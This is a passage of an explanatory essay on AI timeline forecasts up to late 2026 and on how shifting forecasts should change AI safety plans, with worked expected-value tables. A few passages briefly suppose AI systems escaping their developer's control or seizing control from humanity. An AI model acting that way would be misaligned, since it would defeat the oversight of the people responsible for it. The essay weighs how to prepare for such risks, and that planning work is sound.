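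The other new method used revenue. The leading company's revenue had grown about tenfold for every 15-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which was then rising by about 15 points a year. The forecasters extended this relationship until revenue reached the level they would expect of a company that had just built an Automated Coder. They assumed that revenue growth would soon slow to between fivefold and sevenfold a year. At sixfold a year, revenue doubles in less than five months, so getting the required level wrong by a factor of two would move the forecast by less than five months. But revenue also depends on profit margins and on how many chips a company uses to serve customers, and both can change without AI improving.

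Kokotajlo was struck that forecasts based on time horizon, uplift and revenue gave almost the same date. This agreement is less reassuring because the same people chose the inputs for all three. They tried to choose them before seeing the results, but said they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views, and Lifland had seen the simple uplift model's results before choosing his uplift estimates. Their overall forecasts moved only slightly earlier. Brendan Halstead, a co-author, thought the model was overconfident and lowered its 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60%.

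The group also clarified what its dates meant. From August, the forecasters assumed that companies would develop AI as fast as technically possible. Some had already been assuming this, although their published notes implied that they allowed for delays such as government regulation. Forecasters who assume no deliberate slowdown give earlier dates than those who allow for one, even if they agree about the technology.

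### How closely events followed *AI 2027*

The August update also compared *AI 2027* with what had happened and found that AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, up from 65% in the group's review of 2025. The group calculated that the Automated Coder would arrive in mid-2027 at 75% of the scenario's pace, or in early 2028 at 60%.

The scenario had been right about coding. Its authors thought the chapter on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had described that period very well. Its account of mid-2026 was less accurate. The Chinese government did not appear to have merged the country's leading AI projects, and American companies were less secure than the fictional OpenBrain. In the scenario, Chinese models were about six months behind the American leader. On Epoch AI's index the gap was about four months, though the scenario's authors suspected the true gap was larger.

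These results were too uneven for a single percentage to summarize well. The overall figure depends on which measures are included and how they are averaged. The group had also dropped some older predictions since its first review, so the new figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%. The speed-up of AI research was much further behind the scenario than the other measures, partly because the group had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping researchers when the scenario began. This measure deserves more attention than the others because the scenario's path to superintelligence depends on faster research.

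### Limits of the evidence in mid-2026

By July, METR had too few tasks hard enough to measure the limits of the best models, so Wiblin could say only that they often completed work that would take a person 12 to 24 hours. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were also getting harder to measure. Forecasters had lost much of their best evidence about whether growth was steady or accelerating just as the difference had become important.

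Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* that Claude was writing 80% of the code the company merged, and that Claude's success rate on harder, more open-ended programming tasks had risen from 10% to about 75% in nine months. The amount of code its engineers merged had also increased eightfold, but Anthropic said this was "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain" because it measured the quantity of code and not its quality.

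Another test came closer to measuring research judgement. Anthropic picked cases in which its researchers had gone in the wrong direction, and found that Claude Mythos would have suggested a better one 64% of the time. When the researchers thought they had made a good decision, Mythos suggested a better one only 20% of the time. AI models that could see how each project had turned out judged which direction was better. The results suggest that Mythos could improve on some bad decisions, but they don't show that it had better judgement than the researchers overall.

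Mythos had also raised Anthropic's score on the company's own version of the capabilities index by about six months' worth of progress in three months. If AI were now speeding up AI research, progress should have stayed fast, especially as Anthropic's staff were using Mythos in their work. Instead, it seemed to return to its earlier rate over the next two months. Wiblin suggested that the jump came mainly from the model's size, rumoured to be about five times that of its predecessor, but warned that two data points were too few to be sure.

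A shortage of chips for experiments could also hold back automated research. Wiblin pointed out that Anthropic's research staff had grown from tens to thousands without radically speeding up the company's progress. He thought full automation might only double the pace of research, or make it 10 or 20 times faster. This shortage is a stronger reason to doubt that superintelligence would arrive soon after automated research than to doubt the forecast dates for automated coding.

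### Which forecasters did best

Most of these forecasts came from a small group of people who know each other and use much of the same evidence. But a wider comparison suggests that underestimating progress has been the more common mistake. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have outstanding records of predicting world events, and the general public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts underestimated it too. AI company leaders were slightly too optimistic, since what they predicted within six months usually took six to 18. This is a good reason to give less weight to forecasts that AGI will arrive later, but not to ignore them, because someone can underestimate progress over 18 months and still be right that the last few occupations will take decades to automate.

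### METR's findings and the November forecasts

In November, METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This finding changed several forecasts within days. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as over the previous 19 months, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

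So progress over the whole year had been fast, even though it had seemed to slow down after Mythos. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably contributed to the faster progress in late 2025, which is compatible with explanations like Wiblin's. It also gave two possible reasons why the estimate fell to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic's models might be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models, or the index might have understated how good Anthropic's earlier models were, in which case some of the acceleration would not be real.

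Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. In a document published in August, it said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) concludes from METR's findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" in its safety policy, although the company had told investors only that it might do so imminently.

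Five days after METR's assessment, the AI Futures Project published new forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The group estimated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. METR's central figures imply about the same speedup, since 80% of an extra 0.9 is an extra 0.72. Speeding up overall progress this much takes more than making researchers 1.7 times as productive, because progress also depends on computing power. In August, even Kokotajlo's version of the group's model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. *AI 2027* does not reach this point until five months later.

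Every member of the team now thought that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company with this AI would rather rely on it alone than employ the best human researchers in the world without any AI. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest forecast, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The forecasters also gave TED-AI a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028. As in August, they assumed no deliberate slowdown. They reached their dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher in several ways:

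| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent improvement in AI's research taste at a steady rate | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the growth in uplift that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the growing share of Anthropic's research that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point on the capabilities index | July or December 2027 |
| Keep only the simulations from the August model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

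These five pieces of evidence all rely heavily on data from one company, so they are not independent. The earliest date comes from selecting simulations in which AI was already speeding up research by an unusually large amount. When the forecasters also required the simulations to match a smaller speed-up in May, the date moved later. They had published quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warned that there might be errors, and could not say with confidence why their August model had been wrong.

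The forecast also depends on how much progress has accelerated, which METR is uncertain about. METR said it would not be surprised if the true acceleration was only a factor of 1.3. If AI caused 80% of the increase, it would be making progress about 1.24 times as fast. That is close to the 1.2 that the forecasters used for May, so there would be much less reason to bring the date forward.

In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 below 50%, but not by much. He worried that some people were overreacting, and thought they should have changed their forecasts months earlier because OpenAI and Anthropic had been describing similar progress all year. That criticism is partly fair, but METR's outside check is better evidence than the companies' own reports.

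Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, saw strong evidence in the assessment that AI would automate AI research sooner than he had thought, but only moderate evidence that progress would then accelerate all the way to superintelligence. Progress had roughly doubled without a shortage of computing power stopping it, which ruled out the most pessimistic views about chips. A shortage could still slow progress later, as AI did more of the research.

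In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), Christiano became more specific, giving a one in three chance that, without a slowdown, a superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government would exist within a year. According to Patel, Kokotajlo now expected superintelligence in 2027. The press had changed direction too. On 19 November, Defense One said in its headline for an article by Croxton (2026), *‘I was seriously wrong’*, that superintelligent AI might arrive "as soon as next year".

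### The autumn's mathematics and Anthropic's deadline

Mathematics changed even faster than the forecasts did. In May, an OpenAI model disproved a well-known conjecture about the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs of points in a set can be exactly one unit apart. Wiblin was impressed, but said in July that the "real renaissance in AI mathematics" he had once expected had not arrived. Less than five months later, Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpöge proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics. *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. Other proofs followed quickly, including some from Google.

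These results made Wiblin's remark out of date, but his reasoning may still hold. He had already decided to assume that AI would become superhuman at mathematics and to watch how well it handled messy work such as running a café. A computer can check a proof, just as it can run the tests in Greenblatt's software projects. The proofs are strong evidence that AI can solve extremely hard problems when it can check its progress. How much they should shorten a forecast of automated AI research depends on how much of that research a computer can check.

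In March 2025, Anthropic predicted that "powerful AI" would arrive in late 2026 or early 2027. That autumn, METR's trend implied that AI would manage tasks that take people 16 hours by the end of 2026, and models reached about that level by July 2026. AI now also does mathematical work that would make any human famous. But Redwood Research interpreted the prediction as also requiring AI that could automate virtually all AI research and development. As of early December 2026, Anthropic still depends on human researchers, and Epoch AI has found that the best models don't meet its standard for employees.

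Powerful AI will almost certainly not arrive in the earlier part of Anthropic's range, and for it to arrive in the later part, AI would have to take over most research within a few months. Only the February 2027 result in the table is that early, and the people who calculated it expect a later date. Redwood's 6% estimate has therefore not been proved wrong, though Anthropic's forecast now looks much more likely to miss by a year or two than it did when Redwood made that estimate. Todd found that what company leaders forecast took up to three times as long as they predicted. If the same applies to a prediction made two years ahead, powerful AI would arrive between 2027 and 2031.

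## Should a delay of a few years change AI safety strategy?

Anyone who had planned their AI safety work around Kokotajlo's median date for AGI seemed to gain three or four years during 2025. How much this should change their plans depends on how long the work takes to produce results. A few extra years matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to start a degree, but very little to a company deciding whether to test its models for dangerous behaviour.

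### Work that is useful at any date

Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI at the time, argued in *Why AGI timeline research discourse might be overrated* (2022) that most of the right actions are the same across any reasonable range of dates. In his view, companies need to assess the risks of their systems more rigorously and talk to each other more about safety. Governments and companies need competent, well-intentioned staff. Serious regulation has to start at some point, and basic safety research is always useful. Brundage accepted that AGI in one year would call for different actions from AGI in a hundred.

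He and his colleagues were confident that AI would get much better at producing language and images between 2020 and 2022, but knowing this in advance did not prepare them very well. They still had to study each system once it existed, because some of its risks were impossible to anticipate, and to win over people who had ignored the forecasts.

This is a good reason to continue all the work on Brundage's list despite a four-year delay. But it doesn't settle how to divide time and money among the items, a choice people still have to make because nobody can do all of them at once.

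### A worked example

Greenblatt's 2025 forecasts of fully automated AI research, which Redwood Research published, show how much a delay can change a project's value. Suppose a guide to monitoring today's AI models is useful only if automation arrives before 2029, and a new research institute is useful only if automation arrives later or never. Each project's expected value is its value if useful, multiplied by the chance that it will be useful.

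| Project is useful only if automation arrives | Chance at the start of 2025 | Chance in August 2025 | Change in expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 (the guide) | 25% | 15% | −40% |
| In 2029 or later, or never (the institute) | 75% | 85% | +13% |
| From 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 30% | +20% |
| In 2033 or later, or never | 50% | 55% | +10% |

The guide loses 40% of its expected value, while the institute gains only 13%, because the institute started from a higher figure and the same ten-percentage-point change is a smaller share of it. The last two rows, which also use Greenblatt's forecast for 2033, show that projects useful in the early 2030s gain the most.

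The calculation assumes that each project has value only in its own period, and that its cost and chance of success don't depend on when automation arrives. It also doesn't account for whether effort matters more if AGI comes early.

A large fall in a project's value doesn't necessarily make it the worse choice. If *p* is the chance of automation before 2029 and *V* is what each project is worth when it is useful, the guide is better when

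$$p \times V_{\text{guide}} > (1-p) \times V_{\text{institute}}, \quad \text{or} \quad \frac{V_{\text{guide}}}{V_{\text{institute}}} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The right-hand side is 3 when *p* is 25% and about 5.7 when *p* is 15%, so the ranking flips only if the guide, when useful, is worth between 3 and 5.7 times as much as the institute. If the guide is worth twice as much, the institute was already the better choice at the start of 2025, and if it is worth ten times as much, the guide was still better in August.

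Most real projects also keep some of their value if AGI arrives at another date. If the guide is worth 10 units if AGI arrives before 2029 and 5 if it arrives later, its expected value falls by only 8%, from 6.25 to 5.75.

### Training first or starting now

Suppose someone at the end of 2025 can either start useful work at once or train for *t* years first, and that AGI will make their work irrelevant in *N* years. Training is worthwhile only if it makes them more than *N*/(*N* − *t*) times as useful:

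| Length of training | If AGI arrives at the end of 2027 | If AGI arrives at the end of 2031 |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1.3 times | 1.1 times |
| Two years | Never worthwhile | 1.5 times |
| Five years | Never worthwhile | 6 times |

The delay matters most for training that takes about two years. A short course makes sense at either date, and a five-year PhD is hard to justify at either if the student does nothing useful before graduating. But many PhD students publish useful research, and nobody can be sure that AGI will arrive by 2031. A student who thinks AGI may well take until the 2040s has a much better reason to do a PhD than the table suggests.

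People's options also depend on what they can do now. Whatever they believe about AGI, an experienced researcher at an AI company can contribute before 2027, while a school pupil mostly can't. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) judges that recruiting school and college students is much less valuable if AI automates AI research by the end of 2027 than if this takes until 2035. If AGI arrives in 2031, an undergraduate who became interested in AI safety in 2025 might have three or four years to contribute after graduating.

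### Research that takes years to pay off

Toby Ord, whose work on reasoning models had led some forecasters to expect slower progress, uses books as an example of a slow project in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have an effect, including a year or more after publication. After writing *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival, he assumed there was no time for another. He now thinks he gave too much weight to the lack of time. He sees only a one in five chance that AI will transform the world within five years, so a new book is worth about 80% of what it would be if he knew there was time.

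In a comment on the forum version, *Broad timelines*, Greenblatt put the chance of fully automated AI research within five years at 50%, which would leave the same book with half its value. The disagreement is real, but smaller than it looks from the dates 2027 and 2031. Someone certain of AGI in 2027 would see no point in starting a five-year project at the end of 2025, while someone certain of 2031 would expect to finish it just in time. Almost nobody is that certain, so for most people a delay makes slow research more valuable but doesn't settle whether to do it.

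Some projects are too slow to benefit much from four extra years. Ord didn't know what "AI governance" meant when he first met Allan Dafoe, who was trying to found the field. Ten years later, hundreds of people work in it. A new field that started in 2025 and grew at the same pace would still be small in 2031. The delay helps more with research that needs three to five years, such as developing a safety method that doesn't yet work and testing it on several generations of models. If AGI arrived in 2027, researchers would mostly have to improve and apply the methods they already had.

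### Laws and institutions

Laws also take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in 2021, and in August 2026 it gained the power to evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale. A law proposed in 2025 that took equally long would be enforceable in 2030, which is too late for AGI in 2027 but in time for AGI in 2031.

A later date also changes who may be in power when AGI arrives. Ord calculated from one of Kokotajlo's forecasts that there was a 28% chance of AGI during the current US presidential term, 35% during the next and 37% after that. A campaigner who expects AGI in 2027 has to persuade the current administration, while one who expects it in 2031 can also build support among people who might take office in 2029. Helping junior politicians get elected takes even longer to have an effect, because they need time to reach influential positions. Forethought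 thinks this makes most sense if AGI arrives in 2035 or later.

Some policies could help or do harm depending on when AGI arrives. Since 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, which slows Chinese companies down but gives China a reason to build its own chip industry. Ord warns that by 2035 China will have had 13 years to get good at making chips and might be ahead as a result. It would have had five years if AGI arrived in 2027 and nine if it arrived in 2031. Judging the policy therefore requires estimating how quickly China can catch up as well as when AGI will arrive.

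The delay also has a political disadvantage. Brundage later changed his mind about the value of forecasting because he came to think most policymakers won't act unless a situation seems urgent. More time to pass a law is of little use if news of the delay persuades legislators that they don't need to act.

### AGI in 5 to 10 years, or in 15 to 20

Some of Brundage's readers thought he had underestimated how much good strategy depends on when AGI arrives. The most detailed reply, written soon after ChatGPT came out, compared AGI in 5 to 10 years with AGI in 15 to 20, using 2030 as the dividing line.

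The argument was that if AGI arrived before 2030, one of the companies already working on it would probably build it, and governments would have too little time to do much good. Safety advocates should therefore focus on persuading those companies' staff, and recruit senior researchers or young people who could contribute within a few years. They should also take more risks. For example, a funder might back an important new organisation with adequate founders instead of waiting two years for better ones.

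If AGI arrived after 2030, more companies and some governments would have joined the race to build it, and a Chinese developer would be more likely to lead. General recruitment, cooperation with governments and building a safety community in China would then have time to produce results.

One critic replied that nobody should plan around a single date. In the critic's view, moving the median forecast by two years changes the chance that AGI arrives by any particular year by only a few percentage points. Risky plans that look good if AGI is certain to come soon can also do lasting damage if it doesn't. The argument's author agreed that large funders should consider the whole range of dates, though he thought they were usually too cautious. But he thought considering the whole range was too much to ask of individuals, who would do better to choose a year and try to solve their part of the problem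 by then.

Another critic expected governments to get involved before 2030. Private companies do much of the work on cyber weapons, but states fund and direct it, and the same could happen with AI. The draft AI Act already included requirements for general-purpose models. The critic doubted that governments would act strongly enough to reduce the worst risks, because public attention tends to produce weak compromises. The EU's new powers show that there was time to pass a substantial law, but they don't yet show that the law makes catastrophe less likely.

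The argument is convincing for a ten-year gap. It gives less reason to change strategy when the expected date moves from 2027 to 2031, since four years is still a short time to build a safety community in China. Plans can also go out of date quickly. The argument named OpenAI and DeepMind as the most likely to build AGI before 2030 and didn't mention Anthropic, which was among the leaders less than four years later. Someone with four more years may have to spend part of that time getting to know different companies and officials.

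### How fast to spend

Carl Shulman, a researcher, replied to Brundage's article that some decisions, such as how much to spend, do depend on dates. If AGI becomes twice as likely within ten years, a funder should be willing to pay twice as much for a result that would be useful only in that period, because the chance of using it has doubled. This difference can determine whether very expensive projects go ahead, such as supporting a preferred AI company or increasing chip production, which could absorb billions of dollars a year. Brundage agreed that these might be more sensitive to dates than the policies he had in mind.

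The date also affects whether to save. Suppose, as an extreme case, that money becomes useless to a safety funder once AI automates its own research, and that until then a dollar does equal good whenever the funder spends it. Saving a dollar until the start of 2029 makes sense only if it grows enough to make up for the risk that automation comes first:

$$\text{required growth} = \frac{1}{1-p}$$

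At the start of 2025, Greenblatt put the chance at 25%, so money had to grow by a third in four years, or about 7.5% a year, to be worth saving rather than spending. In August, he put the chance at 15%, which lowered the required growth to 18% in just under three and a half years, or about 5% a year. A funder earning 6% a year would have had a reason to spend in January but to save in August.

In practice, funders can't spend everything well at short notice, and money may still be useful after AGI arrives. Forethought notes that if progress is slow enough once AI automates its own research, funders might be able to pay for large numbers of AI systems to do safety research. It also estimates that the effective altruism community, which supports much AI safety work, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. At that rate, four more years would multiply its resources by 1.5 to 2.4. A change in the forecast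 from 2027 to 2031 is therefore a good reason to spread spending over more years and put more of it into hiring and training.

### Preparing for an emergency

Emergency preparation includes deciding who would respond if an AI system escaped its developer's control, and working out how to reduce risk using only existing safety methods. A median forecast is a poor guide to whether this preparation is worthwhile, because that depends on the chance of needing it soon.

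If AGI has a 25% chance of arriving before 2029, a plan that helps only in that case is worth making if it would then do at least four times as much good as it costs. At 15%, it would have to do 6.7 times as much. A plan that costs a few people's salaries and might prevent a disaster easily meets both thresholds. Ord compares a government that prepares only for late AGI to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

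A delay until 2031 should still change how people prepare. They would have time to rehearse their plans and fix the problems they find, but they would also have to keep updating those plans for new models and new staff.

### Toner's argument that "long" is now short

In *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short* (2025), Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, gives a broader reason not to relax when forecasts get later. She recalls that in 2016 one writer used 8,500 words to justify a more than 10% chance of advanced AI by 2036. Before ChatGPT, people with "short timelines" thought human-level AI might be 10 or 20 years away. They argued that safety research, international agreements and better security at AI companies could take that long, so work on them should start immediately. People with "long timelines" saw no sign of such AI for at least 30 years.

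By 2025, many people with "long" timelines expected human-level AI within 10 or 20 years, a forecast that had once been considered alarming. According to 80,000 Hours, even prominent sceptics Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun thought it was probably about ten years away. Toner wanted immediate investment in measuring what AI can do, understanding how it works internally, and giving governments more technical expertise. All of this would be just as necessary if AGI arrived in 2031 instead of 2027.

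Not every expert has changed their view that much. One of Toner's readers described a room full of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI might soon replace them. But even without agreement among experts, if there is a substantial chance of AGI within 20 years and preparation takes 10 or more, a delay of a few years is no reason to put off preparing.

Toner's argument is strongest as a case for preparing for AGI. It applies equally whether AGI is 5 or 15 years away, so it can't help someone decide what to do first, such as whether to choose a monitoring guide or a research institute.

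### The cost of following every forecast

People who change their plans whenever a forecast moves may end up finishing nothing. In spring 2026, eight months or less after lowering his chance of full automation before 2029, Greenblatt raised it to slightly above where it had started. Suppose the monitoring guide is worth four units if useful and the institute is worth one. Their expected values were then:

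| Forecast | Chance of automation before 2029 | Guide | Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| August 2025 | 15% | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Spring 2026 | 26% | 1.04 | 0.74 |

A team that always chose the better project would have started the guide, switched to the institute in August, and returned to the guide in the spring. Each switch means hiring different people and discarding half-finished work. The August switch would have been worthwhile only if it wasted less than 29% of the institute's value, and that limit would be lower if the guide was nearly complete.

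Greenblatt warned against relying on his exact numbers. Redwood Research published them with a note that his views had moved "a moderate amount over the last week" after more thought.

However, a revision to a forecast won't necessarily reverse the previous one. A forecaster who expects to change a forecast back should do so immediately. Public mood is easier to predict because it tends to go too far. 80,000 Hours thought that both the calm of October 2025 and the excitement of early 2026 had probably done so. But forecasts then kept getting earlier, with the AI Futures Project bringing its dates forward in April 2026 and again in November. A team that had learned to ignore revisions would have missed the most important one.

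### When a new date should change the plan

Switching plans is disruptive, which is a reason to ignore small revisions, but some revisions are large enough to justify it. If the chance of automated AI research within three years rises from 20% to 50%, the guide only has to be worth more than the institute to be the better choice, where before it had to be worth four times as much. Moving the median from 2040 to 2031 might not affect this choice if the chance of automation in the next three years stays the same. The near-term probability is often more useful than the median for urgent decisions.

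Large changes in forecasts also matter for slow projects. Some funders have reportedly refused to support research on raising human intelligence through genetics because they expected AGI to arrive first. Suppose the research would take 20 years. Lowering the chance of AGI in that time from 90% to 40% would raise the chance that the research is finished before AGI from 10% to 60%, making it six times as valuable.

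If the AI Futures Project's November forecast of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is right, the guide is a better choice than the institute, even if the two are equally valuable when useful. OpenAI is also aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The company said in September that it had met its previous goal, an "automated research intern" that can do well-defined tasks lasting several days under human direction. OpenAI may miss its 2028 target, but anyone starting a three-year safety project now should have a plan for what to do if the company meets it.

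Wiblin has changed his mind about whether to slow AI down. In 2023 he decided not to sign a well-known open letter calling for a pause. By July 2026 he had moved his AGI forecast earlier and thought the benefits of slowing down would soon outweigh the drawbacks. He also noted that many people inside AI companies were frightened and wanted more time to understand what they were building. Because Wiblin had been undecided, a year's change in a forecast could sway him, though it would not persuade someone firmly opposed to a pause.

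## Is work aimed at early AGI worth more than work aimed at later AGI?

The choice between the monitoring guide and the research institute depended on when AGI was likely to arrive and on how much good each would do if useful. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how to prepare for very advanced AI, calls the second factor leverage, meaning the expected impact of a strategy if AGI arrives at a particular time.

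Oscar Delaney observes in *What timelines to act on* that people have paid far more attention to the dates than to leverage. Leverage is also harder to estimate, because no benchmark measures it.

### How much more must early work achieve?

The rule for choosing between the guide and the institute applies to any work that is useful only if AGI arrives at the time it was meant for. If *p* is the chance of early AGI and *L* is the leverage of a month's work, early work is the better choice when

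$$\frac{L_{\text{early}}}{L_{\text{late}}} > \frac{1-p}{p}$$

The right-hand side is the odds against early AGI.

Greenblatt's forecasts for Redwood Research show how far this break-even multiple moved:

| Greenblatt's forecast | Chance of automation by about the start of 2029 | Leverage multiple needed |
|---|---|---|
| Start of 2025 | 25% | 3 |
| August 2025 | 15% | 5.7 |
| Spring 2026, full automation | 26% | 2.8 |
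| Spring 2026, slightly easier milestone | 30% | 2.3 |

The November 2026 forecasts of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 would further lower the advantage that early work needs, to below 1 using Lifland and colleagues' odds and slightly above 1 using Mowshowitz's. These forecasts are for a different milestone from Greenblatt's, so they don't belong in the same table, but they suggest that early work no longer needs a large advantage.

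### Reasons to expect more leverage if AGI is early

Fewer people will have worked on AI safety if AGI arrives in 2027 than if it arrives in 2035, so each person's work should matter more. As a rough estimate, if the field grows by 10 to 25% a year, the rate Forethought estimates for the effective altruism community, it would be 2.1 to 6 times as large in 2035 as in 2027. If one more person's impact is inversely proportional to the number already working, a researcher's impact would be greater in 2027 by the same factor.

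The advantage of being early is a better argument for doing research now than for recruiting. Someone who recruits a researcher today may start a chain of recruitment that produces between two and six researchers by 2035. Each would have proportionally less impact, which would cancel out the gain in numbers.

Delaney also thinks it is easier to predict how companies will build AGI if they do it soon. Researchers can study today's language models and the companies that make them, whereas AGI in the 2040s might use a different method and come from a different country. This is a good argument for technical work, though being close to the systems doesn't always make them easy to understand. When METR examined AI's effect on research at Anthropic, much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very uncertain how to combine it.

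A further argument is that work for later AGI can wait. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2029, people who prepared for early AGI can turn to slower projects then, but people who spent those years on slow projects can't go back and prepare for 2027. Suppose that waiting until 2029 costs a slow project a fraction *c* of its value. Doing the early work first is then the better plan when

$$\frac{L_{\text{early}}}{L_{\text{late}}} > c \times \frac{1-p}{p}$$

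If a project loses a fifth of its value by waiting, the multiple needed at Greenblatt's 15% falls from 5.7 to about 1.1. This is probably the strongest argument for early work, but it is much weaker for anything that grows over time. A field that grows by 10 to 25% a year and starts three years late will always be 25 to 49% smaller than it would have been, so the multiple is between 1.4 and 2.8. Delaney accepts that nobody can rush community building at the end.

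### How dangerous AGI is changes the answer

Two people who agree about when AGI will arrive may disagree about whether to prioritize early or later AGI because they disagree about how dangerous it is. Delaney argues that someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should expect much of the risk to come from unusually early AGI, because the world would be least prepared for it. Suppose AGI has a 25% chance of arriving early, and the risk of catastrophe is 20% if it does and 5% if it doesn't. Early AGI then contributes 5 percentage points of risk and later AGI contributes 3.75, so early AGI accounts for more than half of the total risk.

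Someone who thinks catastrophe is very likely may reach the opposite conclusion. If early AGI is almost certain to end badly, effort might do more good in the cases where humanity has a better chance. Delaney refers here to a model in which the chance of success follows an S-shaped (logistic) curve as effort increases. If *R* is the current risk, a small amount of extra effort reduces it by an amount proportional to

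$$R(1-R)$$

This is largest when *R* is 50% and close to zero when the outcome is nearly certain either way. With some invented risks, it gives these results:

| | Risk if AGI is early | Risk if AGI is late | Early leverage divided by late leverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimist | 20% | 5% | 0.16 / 0.0475 = 3.4 |
| Pessimist | 95% | 60% | 0.0475 / 0.24 = 0.2 |

The optimist should favour early work if Greenblatt's probability of early AGI is 25% or 30%, but not if it is 15%. The pessimist should favour later work at all three probabilities, and would favour early work only if the probability were above 83%. Nobody knows whether safety work follows such a curve, and a single breakthrough could help enormously even when the risk is 95%. But the example shows that a person's view of the danger can affect this choice more than a large revision to their forecast.

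Delaney lists several other reasons to favour work aimed at later AGI. Many people in AI safety are still junior and will have more influence in ten years. Some international agreements require many steps in order. The current US administration may also be unusually unwilling to regulate AI. Delaney still leans slightly towards work aimed at early AGI, and suggests planning for the date by which one thinks AGI has a 30% chance of arriving. For Greenblatt in spring 2026, that date was the end of 2028. Delaney calls this rule very simplistic, and it is hard to see why the same threshold should suit both a researcher at an AI company and a student.

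### Forethought's three scenarios

Forethought's analysis, written in January 2026 by the philosopher Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor, makes the most detailed case against assuming that early AGI offers more leverage. It compares three dates by which AI might have fully automated AI research and development:

| | End of 2027 | End of 2035 | End of 2045 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Who leads** | Very likely one of today's leading American companies | Probably an American company or government project, but possibly China | The United States or China, about equally likely |
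| **Progress after automation** | Very fast, mainly through better software | Probably slower | Probably slower still |
| **The wider world** | Little use of AI by governments or outside the software industry, and no binding treaties on it | About a decade's experience of AI at least as good as today's | AI has been part of the economy and society for a long time |
| **The safety community** | Rich, but without time to spend most of its money well | Eight more years to build organisations and train people | Much better understanding and more money, but perhaps few good ways to use it |

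The difference in speed has two causes. First, AI can improve software faster than it can improve chip designs, and chip designs faster than companies can expand chip production. AI will probably automate the fastest of these first, so if AGI arrives early, software alone may drive rapid progress. Second, if each improvement in AI is hard to make, AGI will take longer to arrive and will then improve more slowly.

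Slower progress would give governments more warning of each problem. They might also have a long period to use AI that is about as capable as people and still under human control. Forethought expects this to help most with dangers that nearly everyone wants to avoid, such as pandemics, and less with the gradual corruption of human values.

MacAskill and Taylor then distinguish between two aims. One is to prevent an AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from humanity. The other is to improve the future that follows if there is no takeover, for example by stopping a small group from using AI to stage a coup. Success at either is worth more if the other also goes well:

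$$\text{value of preventing takeover} = \text{reduction in risk} \times \text{value of the future without takeover}$$

$$\text{value of improving the future} = \text{improvement} \times \text{chance of avoiding takeover}$$

The usual argument for prioritizing work aimed at early AGI is based only on how much that work would reduce risk. If AGI in 2027 would probably lead to a dictatorship even without an AI takeover, preventing a takeover would achieve less.

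### How good would the future be without a takeover?

MacAskill and Taylor each estimated the chance of a "near-best" future, one almost as good as any that humanity could achieve. They assumed that it requires four things to go right, and multiplied their probabilities:

| What has to go right | Taylor: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 | MacAskill: 2027 / 2035 / 2045 |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 people don't end up controlling nearly everything | 76% / 80% / 75% | 80.1% / 86.5% / 80.1% |
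| No other catastrophe, such as a war or an engineered pandemic | 97% / 96% / 95% | 98.5% / 97% / 95.5% |
| Enough people with good enough values have power | 57% / 65% / 55% | 16% / 19.5% / 13.7% |
| They think their values through, and can bargain with people who disagree | 50% / 55% / 40% | 34.5% / 41.6% / 40.1% |
| **All four** | **21% / 27% / 16%** | **4.4% / 6.8% / 4.2%** |

Both found 2035 the best of the three dates, by 30 to 50% over 2027. (Forethought's own table gives 14% for Taylor's 2045 result, but the four probabilities multiply to 16%. This reduces Taylor's advantage for 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%.)

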